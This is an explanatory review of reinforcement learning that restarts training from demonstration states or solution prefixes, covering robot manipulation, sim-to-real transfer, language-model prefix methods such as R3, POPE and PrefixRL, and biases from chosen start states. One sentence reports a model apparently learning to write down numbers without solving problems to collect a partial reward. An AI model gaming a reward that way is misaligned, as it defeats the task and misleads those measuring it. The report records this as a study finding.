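The six main tasks included screwing a leg into a table, putting a drawer into a cabinet and inserting a peg. Yin and colleagues compared OmniReset with three methods that each had 100 expert demonstrations. The first added an imitation term and always began from ordinary starts. The second followed *DeepMimic*, resetting to random recorded moments and rewarding the robot for staying close to the recording. The third used a curriculum of recorded states similar to DemoStart's.

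All three made some progress when the object always began within a 2-centimetre square. When it could begin anywhere in a 40-by-30-centimetre area, they often learned to finish the task from near the goal but struggled from the beginning. OmniReset reached 95 per cent on the peg, 94 per cent on the table leg and 90 per cent on the drawer.

A hundred demonstrations spread over that area is one for every 12 square centimetres, even before counting the ways the object can be turned. That may be too few if the learner trains only near recorded states, but human-reached states may still be adequate for varied layouts. With only 20 demonstrations, DiscoDemo's simulated policy learned to pick up a banana lying at any angle in an area of 23 by 30 centimetres. DiscoDemo and DemoStart both move on to ordinary layouts during training, whereas the comparison curriculum that Yin and colleagues describe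 draws its start states from the demonstrations.

OmniReset also relies on much human knowledge. Its designers decided that reaching, touching, holding and nearly finishing were the situations that mattered, much as Go-Explore's designers defined the cells for their robot arm. OmniReset rewards the learner for bringing the gripper to the object and the object to its goal, with the same formula for every task, so its reward isn't sparse. When Florensa and colleagues added a distance reward to their reverse curriculum, it made little difference in the ring task but considerably worsened the results in the key task, so starting near the goal doesn't always make such a reward harmless. OmniReset covers tasks in which the robot moves one rigid object to a goal, and it depends on a program that can find good grips. Yin and colleagues leave open whether it will work for two arms or a hand with fingers.

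### What to do with a real robot

All these methods load states into a simulator, and some of those states can't be set directly on a real robot. A real arm can move its joints to recorded angles, but that doesn't put a half-inserted plug back in place, and a real humanoid can't start in the middle of a backflip.

A person can sometimes set up the scene by hand. Park and colleagues did this when they compared DiscoDemo with seven alternatives on a real arm, reproducing the same object layouts for every method in a total of 640 trials. Training would require far more setups. Their simulated learner trained for 50 million steps at 20 steps a second, which would take a real arm 29 days of continuous movement. Because no attempt lasts longer than 30 seconds, someone would have to set up the scene at least 83,000 times. Hand placement also restores only positions, so it suits a block on a table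 but not an object in motion.

A robot can also reach a useful state through its own actions instead of being reset to it. In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a fixed *guide policy* that can already do part of the task acts for the first H steps of each attempt, and the learner takes over from there. H starts close to the full length of the task and shrinks as the learner improves. *Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as replacing the task's start-state distribution with an easier one, which a demonstration reset also does. The version of Go-Explore that returns to a cell through its own actions uses the same idea.

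The guide has to reach the states that a good policy would visit, but it doesn't have to know the best action in each of them. Under that condition, *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* proves that a learner with simple random exploration can learn from polynomially many samples. Unlike loading a state, jump-starting requires a working policy, not just a recording, and running the guide takes time in every attempt. In Tao and colleagues' simulated tasks, where exact resets were available, their method did much better than jump-starting.

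In most recent work, designers train a policy in simulation and transfer the result to a real robot. The simulated policy usually receives the exact position of every object, which a real robot doesn't have. The designers therefore record many of the simulated policy's successful attempts and train a second policy to imitate them from camera images. They also vary the lighting, camera positions, friction and object weights, so that the policy doesn't rely on details the simulator gets wrong. DemoStart leaves the physics unchanged in attempts that start from recorded states, perhaps because a recorded grip might slip if the friction changed.

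Without further training on the real robot, Bauza and colleagues' camera policies lifted a plug in 97 per cent of attempts, turned a cube to the right side in 97 per cent, and inserted the plug in 64 per cent. The tight fit made insertion much less reliable than in simulation, where the camera policy had succeeded 99 per cent of the time. It still did better than a policy trained to imitate 2,067 successful human demonstrations on the real robot. Recording those demonstrations, along with the failed ones, took 27 hours, compared with half an hour for the 20 simulated demonstrations.

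The DemoStart paper also describes a simulated policy trained with hand-designed rewards for partial progress, which inserted the plug as reliably as DemoStart's own policy. But its movements were so jerky that the camera policy trained to copy them succeeded only 20 per cent of the time, even in simulation. How a policy performs a task can therefore matter as much for transfer as its success rate.

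OmniReset's camera policies learned from 80,000 simulated attempts per task. On the real robot, they inserted the peg 85 per cent of the time, screwed in the table leg 56 per cent of the time, and fitted the drawer 15 per cent of the time. The drawer policy had succeeded 84 per cent of the time in simulation. Many successes came after the robot dropped the object and tried again; it inserted the peg on the first grasp in only 22 per cent of attempts. Policies trained to imitate 100 real demonstrations succeeded about 2 per cent of the time, though they had far less data.

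Park and colleagues compared seven methods more evenly by training the same camera-based robot model on 3,000 successful attempts from each, and also on the 20 original human demonstrations. Each table cell gives the success rate in simulation and then on the real arm, where each method had 20 trials per task.

| Source of training data | Banana into bowl | Stack two cubes | Round peg | Second peg shape |
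|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 human demonstrations | 1% / 0% | 7% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Scripted motion planner | 1% / 20% | 3% / 0% | 6% / 40% | 3% / 5% |
| MimicGen (human movements fitted to new layouts) | 41% / 0% | 49% / 50% | 31% / 25% | 35% / 20% |
| PGDG (varied copies of human movements) | 27% / 0% | 42% / 50% | 15% / 30% | 31% / 20% |
| PLD (learned corrections to a pretrained robot model) | 20% / 5% | 37% / 30% | 28% / 15% | 8% / 5% |
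| ExpertGen (learned steering of a pretrained robot model) | 5% / 30% | 35% / 30% | 34% / 5% | 36% / 5% |
| Reverse curriculum alone | 73% / 45% | 29% / 35% | 39% / 45% | 21% / 30% |
| DiscoDemo (reverse curriculum plus reward for variety) | 85% / 90% | 57% / 75% | 61% / 80% | 45% / 65% |

Averaged over the four tasks, DiscoDemo's data gave 62 per cent in simulation and 78 per cent on the real arm. The reverse curriculum alone came second, with 40 per cent in simulation and 39 per cent on the real arm. MimicGen, which copies human movements without reinforcement learning, averaged 39 per cent in simulation but only 24 per cent on the real arm.

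The gap between the last two rows comes from the reward for variety, because both methods use the same resets. Park and colleagues didn't train a version that always began from ordinary layouts, so we can't tell from their results how much the human-reached states contributed.

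## How do language models start from partial solutions?

A designer can start a language model halfway through a mathematics problem just by adding the first half of a solution to the prompt, whereas starting a robot halfway through a task requires a simulator that can load the scene. The language model's state is the prompt plus the text so far, so it can start from any point in a written solution. It then writes the rest and is rewarded only for the final answer.

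### A prefix as a reset

In an invented example, a baker makes 12 trays of 8 rolls, sells three quarters of the rolls, and divides the rest equally among four shelters. How many rolls does each shelter get? One solution has four lines: 96 rolls in total, 72 sold, 24 left, 6 for each shelter. A model that starts after the third line only has to divide 24 by 4. If it starts after the first line, it has to find three steps, and if it starts from the problem alone, it has to find all four.

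This helps because the usual training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), learns only from differences between attempts at the same problem. Each attempt has an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average reward. The update makes the text of an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. In a group of eight attempts:

- If none succeeds, the average is 0 and every advantage is 0, so the model learns nothing from the problem.
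- If one succeeds, the average is 1/8. The success has an advantage of 7/8 and each failure has −1/8.
- If four succeed, each success has an advantage of 1/2 and each failure −1/2.
- If all eight succeed, every advantage is 0 again.

Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and attempts are sampled in groups of eight. About one group in 125 will contain a success, and the other 124 are wasted. If a prefix raises the success rate to 30 per cent, 94 per cent of groups contain at least one success, and almost none consist entirely of successes.

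Most methods *mask* the prefix, leaving its tokens out of the update, because the model didn't generate them during the attempt. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* that without the mask, the update would make these tokens more or less likely based on what the model wrote after them. In the simplest version of the update, these effects would cancel out, because all the attempts in a group share the prefix and their advantages add up to zero. They don't cancel in versions that also divide by the length of each attempt. Setlur and colleagues add that training directly on text the model would hardly ever write makes the updates unstable.

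The drawback of masking is that the model gets no direct practice at writing the opening. *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (2026) shows this by writing the probability of a whole solution as the probability of its prefix times the probability of the rest given the prefix. Masking trains only the second factor. The paper's method therefore trains on every token of an accepted solution, as if the model had written all of it from the original problem, which is closer to imitation than masking is. A method that keeps the mask has to teach the opening in some other way, for example by shortening the prefix until none is left or by mixing in problems without prefixes.

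### Where to cut the solution

Xi and colleagues were the first to transfer the reverse curriculum fully to language models, with a 2024 method called R3. They first fine-tuned Llama2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, to imitate complete solutions. They then cut each solution at five or six places, using line breaks where there were any, and tried two training schedules. The *staged* version started with the cuts nearest the end of the solution and worked back to the problem alone. R3 itself mixed all the cuts throughout training.

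Imitation alone scored an average of 60.2 per cent across eight tasks in mathematics, logic, reading and inference, and ordinary reinforcement learning scored 61.5 per cent. The staged version reached 62.8 per cent and R3 reached 65.6 per cent, a gain of 4.1 points over ordinary reinforcement learning. In a separate test, three models wrote short programs to solve grade-school problems from the GSM8K dataset, and R3 gained 4.2 points on average. All these scores are the best that each method reached during training, so they probably overstate every method's performance somewhat.

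The staged version did worse because its accuracy dropped sharply at each change of stage. Xi and colleagues think the model overfitted to simple patterns in the short endings and lost part of what it had learned when the task became longer. Salimans and Chen found the backward order vital on Montezuma's Revenge, but their agent began with no ability to play, whereas Llama2-7B could already solve about 42 per cent of the GSM8K problems after imitation. As in the mazes, a learner that often succeeds from most starting points doesn't need them put in order. The staged version also moved back a fifth or a sixth of the solution at a time, a much bigger jump than Salimans and Chen allowed.

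Leaving out the starts furthest from the answer hurt R3's performance most, and leaving out the easiest ones hardly mattered, which suggests that most of the benefit came from the harder starts. Xi and colleagues also tried giving larger rewards for success from harder starts, but this lowered the average score on three tasks from 63.8 per cent to between 58.7 and 60.0 per cent. On GSM8K, a correct answer earned a reward of 1, and a wrong answer earned 0.2 if it was a number. Raising the smaller reward to 0.3 reduced accuracy from 50.5 to 45.4 per cent, possibly because the model learned to write down numbers without solving the problem.

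R3 cuts every solution into the same number of pieces, however hard the problem is. AdaBack, the method of Amani and colleagues, adjusts how much of the solution it reveals for each problem separately. It picks the share at random from a range that starts at 0 to 100 per cent. If it reveals 60 per cent and the model's average reward falls below a threshold, it reveals between 60 and 100 per cent next time. If it then reveals 80 per cent and the model does well enough, the next range is 0 to 80 per cent. Occasionally it reveals nothing, so that the model also practises solving the whole problem.

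The table compares the methods on three sets of mathematics problems, from easiest to hardest. Each cell gives two accuracies, first for a Llama 3 model with one billion parameters and then for one with three billion.

| Problems | Ordinary reinforcement learning | R3 | AdaBack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 7.9% / 63.7% | 41.5% / 74.2% | 39.2% / 73.3% |
| MATH | 6.4% / 15.0% | 7.8% / 19.2% | 9.1% / 19.1% |
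| DeepScaleR | 6.8% / 6.6% | 6.6% / 9.6% | 9.0% / 10.6% |

R3 did slightly better on GSM8K, where each line of a solution is usually one step, so line breaks are good places to cut it. AdaBack did better on DeepScaleR, whose solutions are long and irregular.

Most of the small model's large gain on GSM8K came from having the solutions at all, and only a few points came from using them as starting points. When Amani and colleagues first fine-tuned that model on the same solutions and then used ordinary reinforcement learning, it reached 36.7 per cent. With the larger model, AdaBack's advantage was clearer when they joined pairs of GSM8K problems to make longer ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning scored zero, fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning scored 42.7 per cent, and AdaBack scored 49.2 per cent.

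AdaBack gave no benefit when the model could already solve nearly all the training problems within a few hundred updates, as happened with an instruction-tuned Llama model on MATH. It also works less well on very large datasets, because the model sees each problem too rarely for AdaBack to find where to cut each solution.

*Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) controls the success rate directly. A group of eight attempts gives 16 success-failure pairs to compare if four succeed, but only seven if one succeeds. Beliaev therefore targets a success rate of 50 per cent. Every few updates, the program measures the recent rate, lengthens the prefixes if it is too low, and shortens them if it is too high. Harder problems get somewhat longer prefixes than easier ones. In roughly the last fifth of training, the program shortens all prefixes to zero.

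With the same amount of training computation, this method more than doubled the accuracy of a model with 0.6 billion parameters on new hard problems, compared with GRPO from the bare problem. The accuracy of a model with 1.7 billion parameters rose by a factor of 1.6. The comparison leaves out the computation used to measure the problems' difficulty before training. With fixed prefixes, success rates rose towards 100 per cent as the model improved, so more and more groups gave no training signal. Beliaev concludes that the gain came more from the adjustment than from the prefixes themselves.

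### Human solutions as guidance

Qu and colleagues disagree that adjustment is needed. Their method, POPE (privileged on-policy exploration), uses one fixed prefix for each problem, cut from a solution written by a person or another trusted source. They try a few evenly spaced cuts and keep the shortest prefix from which the model succeeds at least once before training. If no prefix works, they take a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution. They then train on an equal mix of the problems with prefixes and the same problems without them.

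POPE puts the prefix in the prompt, along with an instruction to study the partial solution and continue from where it ends. Qu and colleagues point out that the model can still go back over the prefix, unlike in a hard reset, and they think this is why a fixed prefix is enough. Models that write long solutions often check and redo earlier steps, so they practise states close to the beginning without anyone changing where the prefix ends. Model size may partly explain the disagreement with Beliaev, who found that the gain from adjusting the prefix shrank as models grew. Qu and colleagues used a model with four billion parameters.

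The hard set consists of problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 128 times in a row. The next table gives the main results, all measured without prefixes at test time. Pass@16 is the probability that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, and HMMT is a mathematics tournament that is usually harder than AIME. The last two columns give the success rate of a single attempt.

| Training | Hard problems, single attempt | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
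|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| Hard problems, no prefixes | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| Hard problems, POPE | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
| Imitation of the full solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 33.9% | 24.5% |
| Imitation of the prefix plus the model's own ending | 5.1% | 24.5% | 38.1% | 30.1% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy problems, no prefixes | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% | 37.0% |
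| Hard and 1,000 easy problems, POPE | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% | 40.5% |

Ordinary training made some progress on problems the model had never solved because many of them were very hard rather than impossible. The base model's success rate on these problems was about 0.6 per cent, and a problem with that rate has a 48 per cent chance of remaining unsolved after 128 attempts. Long training therefore gave the model enough lucky successes to learn from.

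Prefixes raised the single-attempt success rate on the hard problems by only two points, but raised pass@16 by almost ten. They helped much more when the training set also contained 1,000 easy problems. Without prefixes, adding the easy problems nearly eliminated progress on the hard ones, which Qu and colleagues attribute to training continuing to improve what already earns rewards. On AIME, most of the improvement came from the easy problems, and adding prefixes to the larger mixture made almost no difference. On HMMT, prefixes added about three points.

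Training the model to imitate the same solutions in full left it much worse than the untrained model on both competitions, presumably because people write solutions in a style very different from the model's own reasoning. Adding reinforcement learning after imitation didn't fix this, because imitation had made the model's choices so predictable that it hardly tried anything new.

A reference solution can also supply rewards instead of starting points. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) use one solution per problem to reward partial progress on each segment. Their model improved on extremely hard mathematics problems where rewarding only the final answer produced no progress. They designed the reward to avoid the biases of earlier schemes, which often led models to settle on worse strategies.

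Qu and colleagues expect their method to fail on some even harder problems, where the model lacks the knowledge to understand the prefix. Training on the solution itself may then be necessary, even though it did harm here.

### A model's own earlier successes

People haven't written solutions to every problem, and good ones are expensive. PrefixRL, the method of Setlur and colleagues, gets most of its prefixes from the model it is about to train. They took a Llama model with eight billion parameters, which they had already trained to write long solutions, and chose 1,000 hard problems that it had failed 512 times each. They then kept sampling until they had one correct solution per problem. At a success rate of one in 2,000, this takes 2,000 attempts on average, but attempts from earlier training runs can often be reused.

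They cut each solution at three random places between 40 and 80 per cent of its length. This gave 3,000 problems with prefixes, and they added the 1,000 original problems without prefixes. The prefix lengths stayed fixed throughout training. A correct solution of 10,000 tokens might produce prefixes of 4,500, 6,000 and 7,800 tokens, so the model usually had less than half of the solution left to write. Shorter attempts take less compute and make the updates less noisy.

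On the original training problems, without prefixes, the Llama model trained with PrefixRL was over 45 percentage points more accurate than the one trained with the best alternative, which was to imitate the correct solutions first and then use ordinary reinforcement learning. PrefixRL also needed about half as much computation to reach the same accuracy, even including the computation used to find the solutions. For a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, the gain in accuracy was about 30 points.

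The improvement carried over to new problems. On AIME 2025, the Llama model's single-attempt success rate rose from 38.2 to 61.3 per cent, or about seven more of the 30 problems, and on HMMT 2025 it rose from 29.2 to 49.4 per cent. Those are the largest gaps, and the gain on AIME over the strongest alternative was 12 percentage points.

Setlur and colleagues also compared PrefixRL with methods that train on the correct solutions during reinforcement learning. These methods have to reweight each token by how likely the current model is to produce it, because the model would rarely write those solutions itself. The weights can be as small as 0.001, and in one run the size of the updates spiked. PrefixRL doesn't need the weights because every token it trains on comes from the current model.

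The difference between these gains and POPE's doesn't show that a model's own text works better than a person's, because the two experiments used different base models and training problems. POPE's base model also already scored 48 per cent on AIME, which left it less room to improve than a model with a lower starting score.

### Practising the ending improves the beginning

In most of these experiments, the training set includes some problems without prefixes, so the model's improvement on them is unsurprising. Setlur and colleagues also trained only on problems with prefixes, and accuracy on problems without them still rose, an effect they call *back-generalization*.

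The researchers trained the model with solution prefixes from a fixed range of lengths and regularly tested it with prefixes of every length and with no prefix. Accuracy improved first at prefix lengths near those used in training, then with shorter prefixes, and eventually without any. When all the training prefixes were very long, accuracy without a prefix took longer to improve, but the improvement was measurable after 800 updates.

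A language model uses the same parameters in every state, so training on the end of a solution also changes how it writes the beginning. This couldn't happen on the cliff walk, where learning the right action in one state has no effect on the others. Setlur and colleagues tested this effect in language models with three problems, each of which the base model solved less than 1 per cent of the time when given 32 attempts. Two of the problems shared a high-level strategy, and the third was unrelated.

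In one experiment, researchers put one of two related problems and its full solution in the prompt, and trained the model to solve the other. Given four attempts, the model then solved the training problem 63 per cent of the time. It also solved the problem from the prompt 60 per cent of the time, without seeing the solution and without having trained on it. Ordinary training on the same training problem reached only 18 per cent and transferred little to the other problem. Putting an unrelated problem in the prompt gave no such benefit. The effect is striking, but three problems are too few to show how common it is.

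Qu and colleagues explain the transfer as a kind of stitching. With a prefix, the model learns to finish from a promising intermediate state. When it later works on the problem without the prefix, it only has to reach that state or one like it, because it already knows how to continue. This works only if the states it visits with and without the prefix overlap somewhat, and going back over earlier steps creates that overlap.

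A test of this explanation changed the prompt to tell the model not to repeat, paraphrase or refer to any of the partial solution, and to begin directly with the next step. The model became better at problems given with a partial solution but worse at the same problems without one. In one example examined closely, the solution it wrote without a partial solution no longer used ideas from the human solution.

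Setlur and colleagues doubt that stitching fully explains the results, since their models sometimes transferred a strategy missing from the prefix. The two accounts are compatible, because both depend on the model treating different texts as similar situations, but they have different implications for design. If overlap is essential, the model must be free to revisit the prefix, and a strict reset that only lets it move forward would teach it less about the beginning.

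### Rebuilding the workspace

A transcript alone can't restore the files that a coding agent has edited, so Zhu and colleagues replay the recorded actions. To start halfway through a saved 20-step attempt at fixing a bug, for example, their program feeds the first ten responses through the same software that handles the agent's ordinary responses. This repeats the edits and tests, and then the current model takes over. The training update leaves out the ten replayed responses.

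This avoids storing copies of the whole workspace and is faster than having the model write those steps again. It works only if the tools give the same results each time, which was also a condition for replaying Go-Explore's lists of button presses. Zhu and colleagues saw no failures from inconsistent tool results in their experiments.

Their method, called Prefix Sampling, takes all its prefixes from the model's own recent attempts. Each problem gets eight attempts:

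- If none or all succeed, the program discards the group.
- If one or two succeed, it replays the opening of a success, to make the problem easier.
- If three to five succeed, it trains on the group as it is.
- If six or seven succeed, it replays the opening of a failure, to make the problem harder.

The program adjusts the length of the openings to bring the success rate close to 50 per cent. It still trains on the original group when some attempts succeed and some fail.

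Zhu and colleagues tested the agents on SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 real software problems. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, Prefix Sampling reached a best score of 29.5 per cent, compared with 27.4 per cent for ordinary training. It matched ordinary training's best score in about 66 hours instead of 133. With a 32-billion-parameter model, it did so in about 173 hours instead of 268. Zhu and colleagues ran each training setup only once, testing each checkpoint eight times, so the gain in speed is better supported than the two-point gain in score.

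Another experiment on mathematics problems separated the effects of successful and failed openings. Ordinary training took 211 updates to reach its best score on the training problems. Replaying only successful openings reduced this to 186, and replaying both kinds reduced it to 110. Much of the benefit therefore came from making the model recover from failed openings. Human solutions would rarely supply these, because people don't usually publish their mistakes.

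Prefix Sampling can't help with a problem that the model never solves, since there is no successful attempt to replay. For those problems, a designer still needs a solution from a person, another model or a much longer search.

### Restarting an unfinished puzzle

A puzzle solver can also restart from an incomplete or incorrect answer. *Not Too Hard, Not Too Easy* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) connects a language model to a small network that repeatedly revises a whole Sudoku grid or a path through a maze. The program saves states along the way and measures how much a fixed number of revisions by the network improves each one. It restarts training from the state whose improvement is closest to a target, restoring the saved answer and the network's memory.

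Qwen3-1.7B solved 64.4 per cent of very hard Sudoku puzzles with this method, compared with 7.2 per cent for a version that learned only from the final grid. On hard mazes, the score rose from 86.0 to 91.1 per cent. The gains were similar with four other language models, although each result comes from a single run.

The network trains towards the known correct answer instead of discovering it through rewards, so this isn't reinforcement learning in the usual sense. A second, already trained network also helped teach it in some updates, so the restarts may not account for the whole difference. Still, the experiment suggests that choosing a useful intermediate state can help even when the correct answer is available from the beginning.

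### Resets when people judge the answer

Tasks like writing a summary or giving advice have no single correct answer to check against. Designers therefore often train a *reward model* to predict which of two texts a person would prefer, then train the language model to write text that the reward model scores highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model ordinarily starts every attempt from the prompt.

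Dataset Reset Policy Optimization, Chang and colleagues' method, sometimes starts generating partway through a text from the preference data. For example, if the dataset contains a 40-word summary that people preferred, the model might receive the first 15 words and write its own ending. The reward model then scores the result.

Chang and colleagues argue for resetting to points within texts people preferred because those texts lead through states worth learning from. In mathematics, resets keep updates from vanishing when every attempt in a group gets the same reward. That problem is rare here because a reward model gives almost every text a different score. Chang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their method learns to do at least as well as any policy whose behaviour the dataset covers, using a limited number of samples.

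"Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF" tested its method on summaries of online posts and on conversations meant to be helpful and harmless. GPT-4 preferred the method's texts more often than those from PPO or direct preference optimization. PPO always starts from the prompt, and direct preference optimization learns from the preferred and rejected texts without generating new ones. GPT-4's preferences are only a substitute for human judgments.

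### Who wrote the prefixes

The methods in this section take their partial solutions from very different authors.

| Work | Source of the text or state |
|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | People for the grade-school mathematics; an existing collection of explanations for the reading and inference tasks |
| Amani and colleagues | Reference solutions supplied with the datasets |
| Qu and colleagues | Human-written solutions |
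| Setlur and colleagues | The model itself before training, or a model from another family |
| Beliaev | DeepSeek-R1, another language model |
| Zhu and colleagues | The model's own recent attempts, including failures |
| Chen and colleagues | The solver's own unfinished answers |
| Chang and colleagues | A language model, with people choosing between its texts |

POPE provides the clearest evidence about human-reached states in hard mathematics. Setlur and colleagues came closest to testing whether it matters who wrote a prefix. They trained the Llama model on prefixes from Qwen, which worked about as well as Llama's own, although Llama would have been much less likely to write them. This is encouraging for human prefixes, which a model would also be unlikely to write. But Qwen writes out its reasoning at length, including false starts, and human solutions usually leave most of that out.

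## Which biases does the choice of start states give the learner?

Reinforcement learning raises a policy's average reward over the attempts it makes, so moving the starting points can change which policy comes out best. When attempts begin in states drawn from a restart distribution μ, training maximises

J(μ) = Σ μ(s) V(s)

where V(s) is the policy's expected reward from state s onwards and the sum covers every state in which an attempt can begin. A state with a large μ(s) counts heavily. A state with μ(s) = 0 matters only if the learner passes through it after starting somewhere else.

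### Two regions and one small network

The weights on start states matter when a small network or short training means that getting better in one place makes the learner worse in another. In an invented example, a game begins in a cave 80 per cent of the time and in a forest 20 per cent of the time. A person has recorded mostly forest levels, so 80 per cent of training attempts begin in the forest. The network can represent only one of two policies.

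| Policy | Success from the cave | Success from the forest | Average over training starts | Average over the game's own starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave specialist | 90% | 30% | 42% | 78% |
| Forest specialist | 60% | 80% | 76% | 64% |

Training produces the forest specialist, which wins 64 per cent of real games, although 78 per cent was possible. It would produce the cave specialist only if more than 62.5 per cent of attempts began in the cave. The mismatch coefficient limits the size of such a loss, but the direction of the bias depends on where the demonstrator went.

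### The demonstrator's route

Resnick and colleagues describe a maze in which they expect backplay to do worse than ordinary training, though they did not run the experiment. The demonstration goes down into a basin and takes a long route to the exit, although there is a shorter way up the side. A learner that always begins at the start has many chances to find the shorter way by chance, while a backplay learner spends most of its early training on the demonstrator's route.

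In their other mazes, the learner earns 1 at the exit and loses 0.03 per step. Under that reward, a recorded route of 20 steps would earn 0.40, while an 8-step shortcut from the same starting square would earn 0.76.

For most of training, following the recording is the right choice. From a square k steps before the exit, the learner can reach the exit by going forward k steps, or by walking back 20 − k steps and then taking the shortcut. Going forward is quicker when k is below 14, so what the learner learns from the 13 squares nearest the exit is correct but doesn't include the shortcut.

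If each of the 20 squares gets an equal number of attempts, only one attempt in 20 starts where the shortcut begins, and those attempts come last. By then the learner has a route that works. If it takes the recorded direction 95 per cent of the time, about one attempt in 400 overall enters the shortcut, and that attempt still needs seven more correct moves through unfamiliar squares. An attempt that goes one step down the shortcut, turns back and follows the recorded route earns 0.34 instead of 0.40, so training discourages the first step towards the better solution.

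The schedule that Resnick and colleagues used in their real mazes would begin more attempts at the true start than this, but only late in training. With a 20-step recording, no attempt would begin there for the first 1,050 epochs, or about 108 million moves. In the next stage, three quarters of attempts would begin there.

Smaller flaws in a recording are easier to remove. In the real mazes, backplay nearly always came close to the shortest path even when the recording wasted ten steps, probably because the learner could cut those steps a few at a time and gain reward with each cut. In Atari games, discounting also rewards small cuts. Ecoffet and colleagues multiplied the value of later rewards by 0.999 for each step of delay, so a 100-step detour reduces the value of everything after it by about 10 per cent. *Go-Explore* reports that training removed unnecessary actions from the routes its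 search had found. The learner can't improve gradually in this way when a shortcut gives a reward only at its far end.

### Endings get the most practice

A reverse curriculum also gives the learner more practice on the late steps of a task than on the early ones. If a 20-step route has one training stage starting from each step, and each stage has the same number of successful attempts, the learner practises the last step in all 20 stages and the first step in only one. The last five steps get 43 per cent of the practice and the first five get 7 per cent.

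Exploring from scratch has the opposite bias. On the cliff walk, a beginner takes the first step in every attempt, the second in half of them, and the last in almost none. Which bias does more harm depends on which part of the task is hard. In the four-map version of Pommerman, Resnick and colleagues spent the first 150 epochs on starts within 127 steps of the end of the game, although games could last 800 steps. This suited the game because beginners die early in it. In the block-stacking experiments of Nair and colleagues, late starts made the agent overvalue late states and slightly harmed its performance on short stacks.

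Starting late may also discourage a learner from using its memory. Many situations in Pitfall look alike, so a player has to remember where it has been. But the backward algorithm starts the agent mid-game, without the history of earlier rooms. *Go-Explore* suggests this as one reason its designers could not turn their full-length Pitfall routes into reliable policies. They succeeded after cutting the routes to at most half the length, but shorter routes are also easier for other reasons, so the explanation remains untested.

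The learner may get no practice with what happens after a recording ends. In the shelf task used by Ecoffet and colleagues, the demonstration ended when the object reached the shelf, so a policy could have matched it by putting the object where it would immediately roll out. They therefore let the simulated arm continue for up to 54 more steps and subtracted a point if the object left the shelf.

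### When matching the demonstrator is enough

The backward algorithm moves the starting point back once 20 per cent of attempts equal or beat the demonstrator's score on the rest of the game. Training can therefore move on before the agent learns a better ending that it could have found. The rule doesn't cap what the agent can learn, because the reward still favours higher scores.

The rule can also favour risky play. Suppose the demonstrator scored 1,000 points from a state by making a dangerous jump. One policy makes the jump successfully a fifth of the time and otherwise scores nothing, for an average of 200. Another skips the jump and scores 900 every time. Only the first policy passes the test, because the second never reaches 1,000. Maximising average reward would lead the learner to the second policy, so the starting point would not move. The designer would then have to lower the standard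 or add enough randomness to make the learner try the jump.

Ecoffet and colleagues made the test stricter by failing any attempt in which the agent falls more than 50 frames behind the demonstration on Atari, so a slower and safer route may never count. They also loosened it by moving the starting point back as soon as 10 per cent of attempts succeed, and by letting an agent that matches the demonstration keep playing for a random number of extra frames, up to about 1,100, so that it has a chance to find rewards beyond the recording.

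Agents vary in how closely they stay to the demonstrator's level. Salimans and Chen's Montezuma's Revenge agent beat its one demonstration by only 4 per cent, while the Pitfall policies in *Go-Explore* beat the best of their demonstrations by about 30 per cent. Agents can evidently improve a lot on what they are shown, at least when they have several demonstrations.

Tasks with only success or failure avoid the problem of a demanding score, but the test then doesn't measure quality. A program that counts correct answers will move the starting point back after a lucky guess just as it would after a sound argument.

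### Mistakes that competent people don't make

A good player rarely stands in the wrong place with an enemy approaching, so recordings of good players contain few states from which the learner can practise escaping. Salimans and Chen's edited recording contains even fewer. The learner makes some mistakes through its own random actions, but these are mostly small and near the recorded route.

Salimans and Chen tested the finished agent in three ways that may expose this gap:

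- At every frame, the game repeated the previous action with a probability of 25 per cent. These sticky actions reduced the average score from 74,500 to about 10,000.
- The agent took a random action 1 per cent of the time, and its average fell to 8,400. At 15 choices a second, a 12-minute game would contain about 108 random actions.
- The game began with a random wait of up to 30 steps. This did little harm, and most attempts still matched the demonstration's score.

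The last result shows that the agent had not just memorised a list of button presses, because a wait at the start changes the timing of what follows. The agent could adjust to one small disturbance but not to continual ones.

Narrow start states are only one possible explanation for the drop. The agent trained without sticky actions, and its policy had become nearly deterministic, so it had little experience of its buttons failing to respond. Sticky actions also make the game harder for people, and Salimans and Chen say from informal experience that human scores fall significantly, though by less. Small weaknesses also have a large effect on the score, since an agent that dies slightly more often loses all the points it would have collected later.

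*Go-Explore* provides evidence that the lack of noise in training mattered a great deal. Its policies also started from demonstration states, but they trained with sticky actions and averaged 43,763 in the same kind of test. Starting from demonstration states therefore doesn't prevent a policy from coping with noise. The comparison isn't clean, because the demonstrations differed too. Measuring the effect of the start states alone would require training two agents with the same noise, one from a flawless recording and the other from a recording with mistakes left in. Salimans and Chen report no such comparison.

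Neural networks are often overconfident about inputs unlike those they trained on, as Ecoffet and colleagues point out, and this makes poor coverage more serious. A policy that has strayed from its usual route may therefore keep choosing one bad action instead of trying several.

The evidence that practising from mistakes helps is more direct for language models. Zhu and colleagues found that their model learned much faster when they replayed failed openings as well as successful ones.

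### What exploring from scratch favours

Ordinary starts don't give unbiased training either, because a learner that depends on its own successes learns most where it already succeeds. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, studied what happens when one network has to learn several things this way at once, such as how to play from several starting points. (They named the problem after a plot that looks somewhat like a ray, the fish.)

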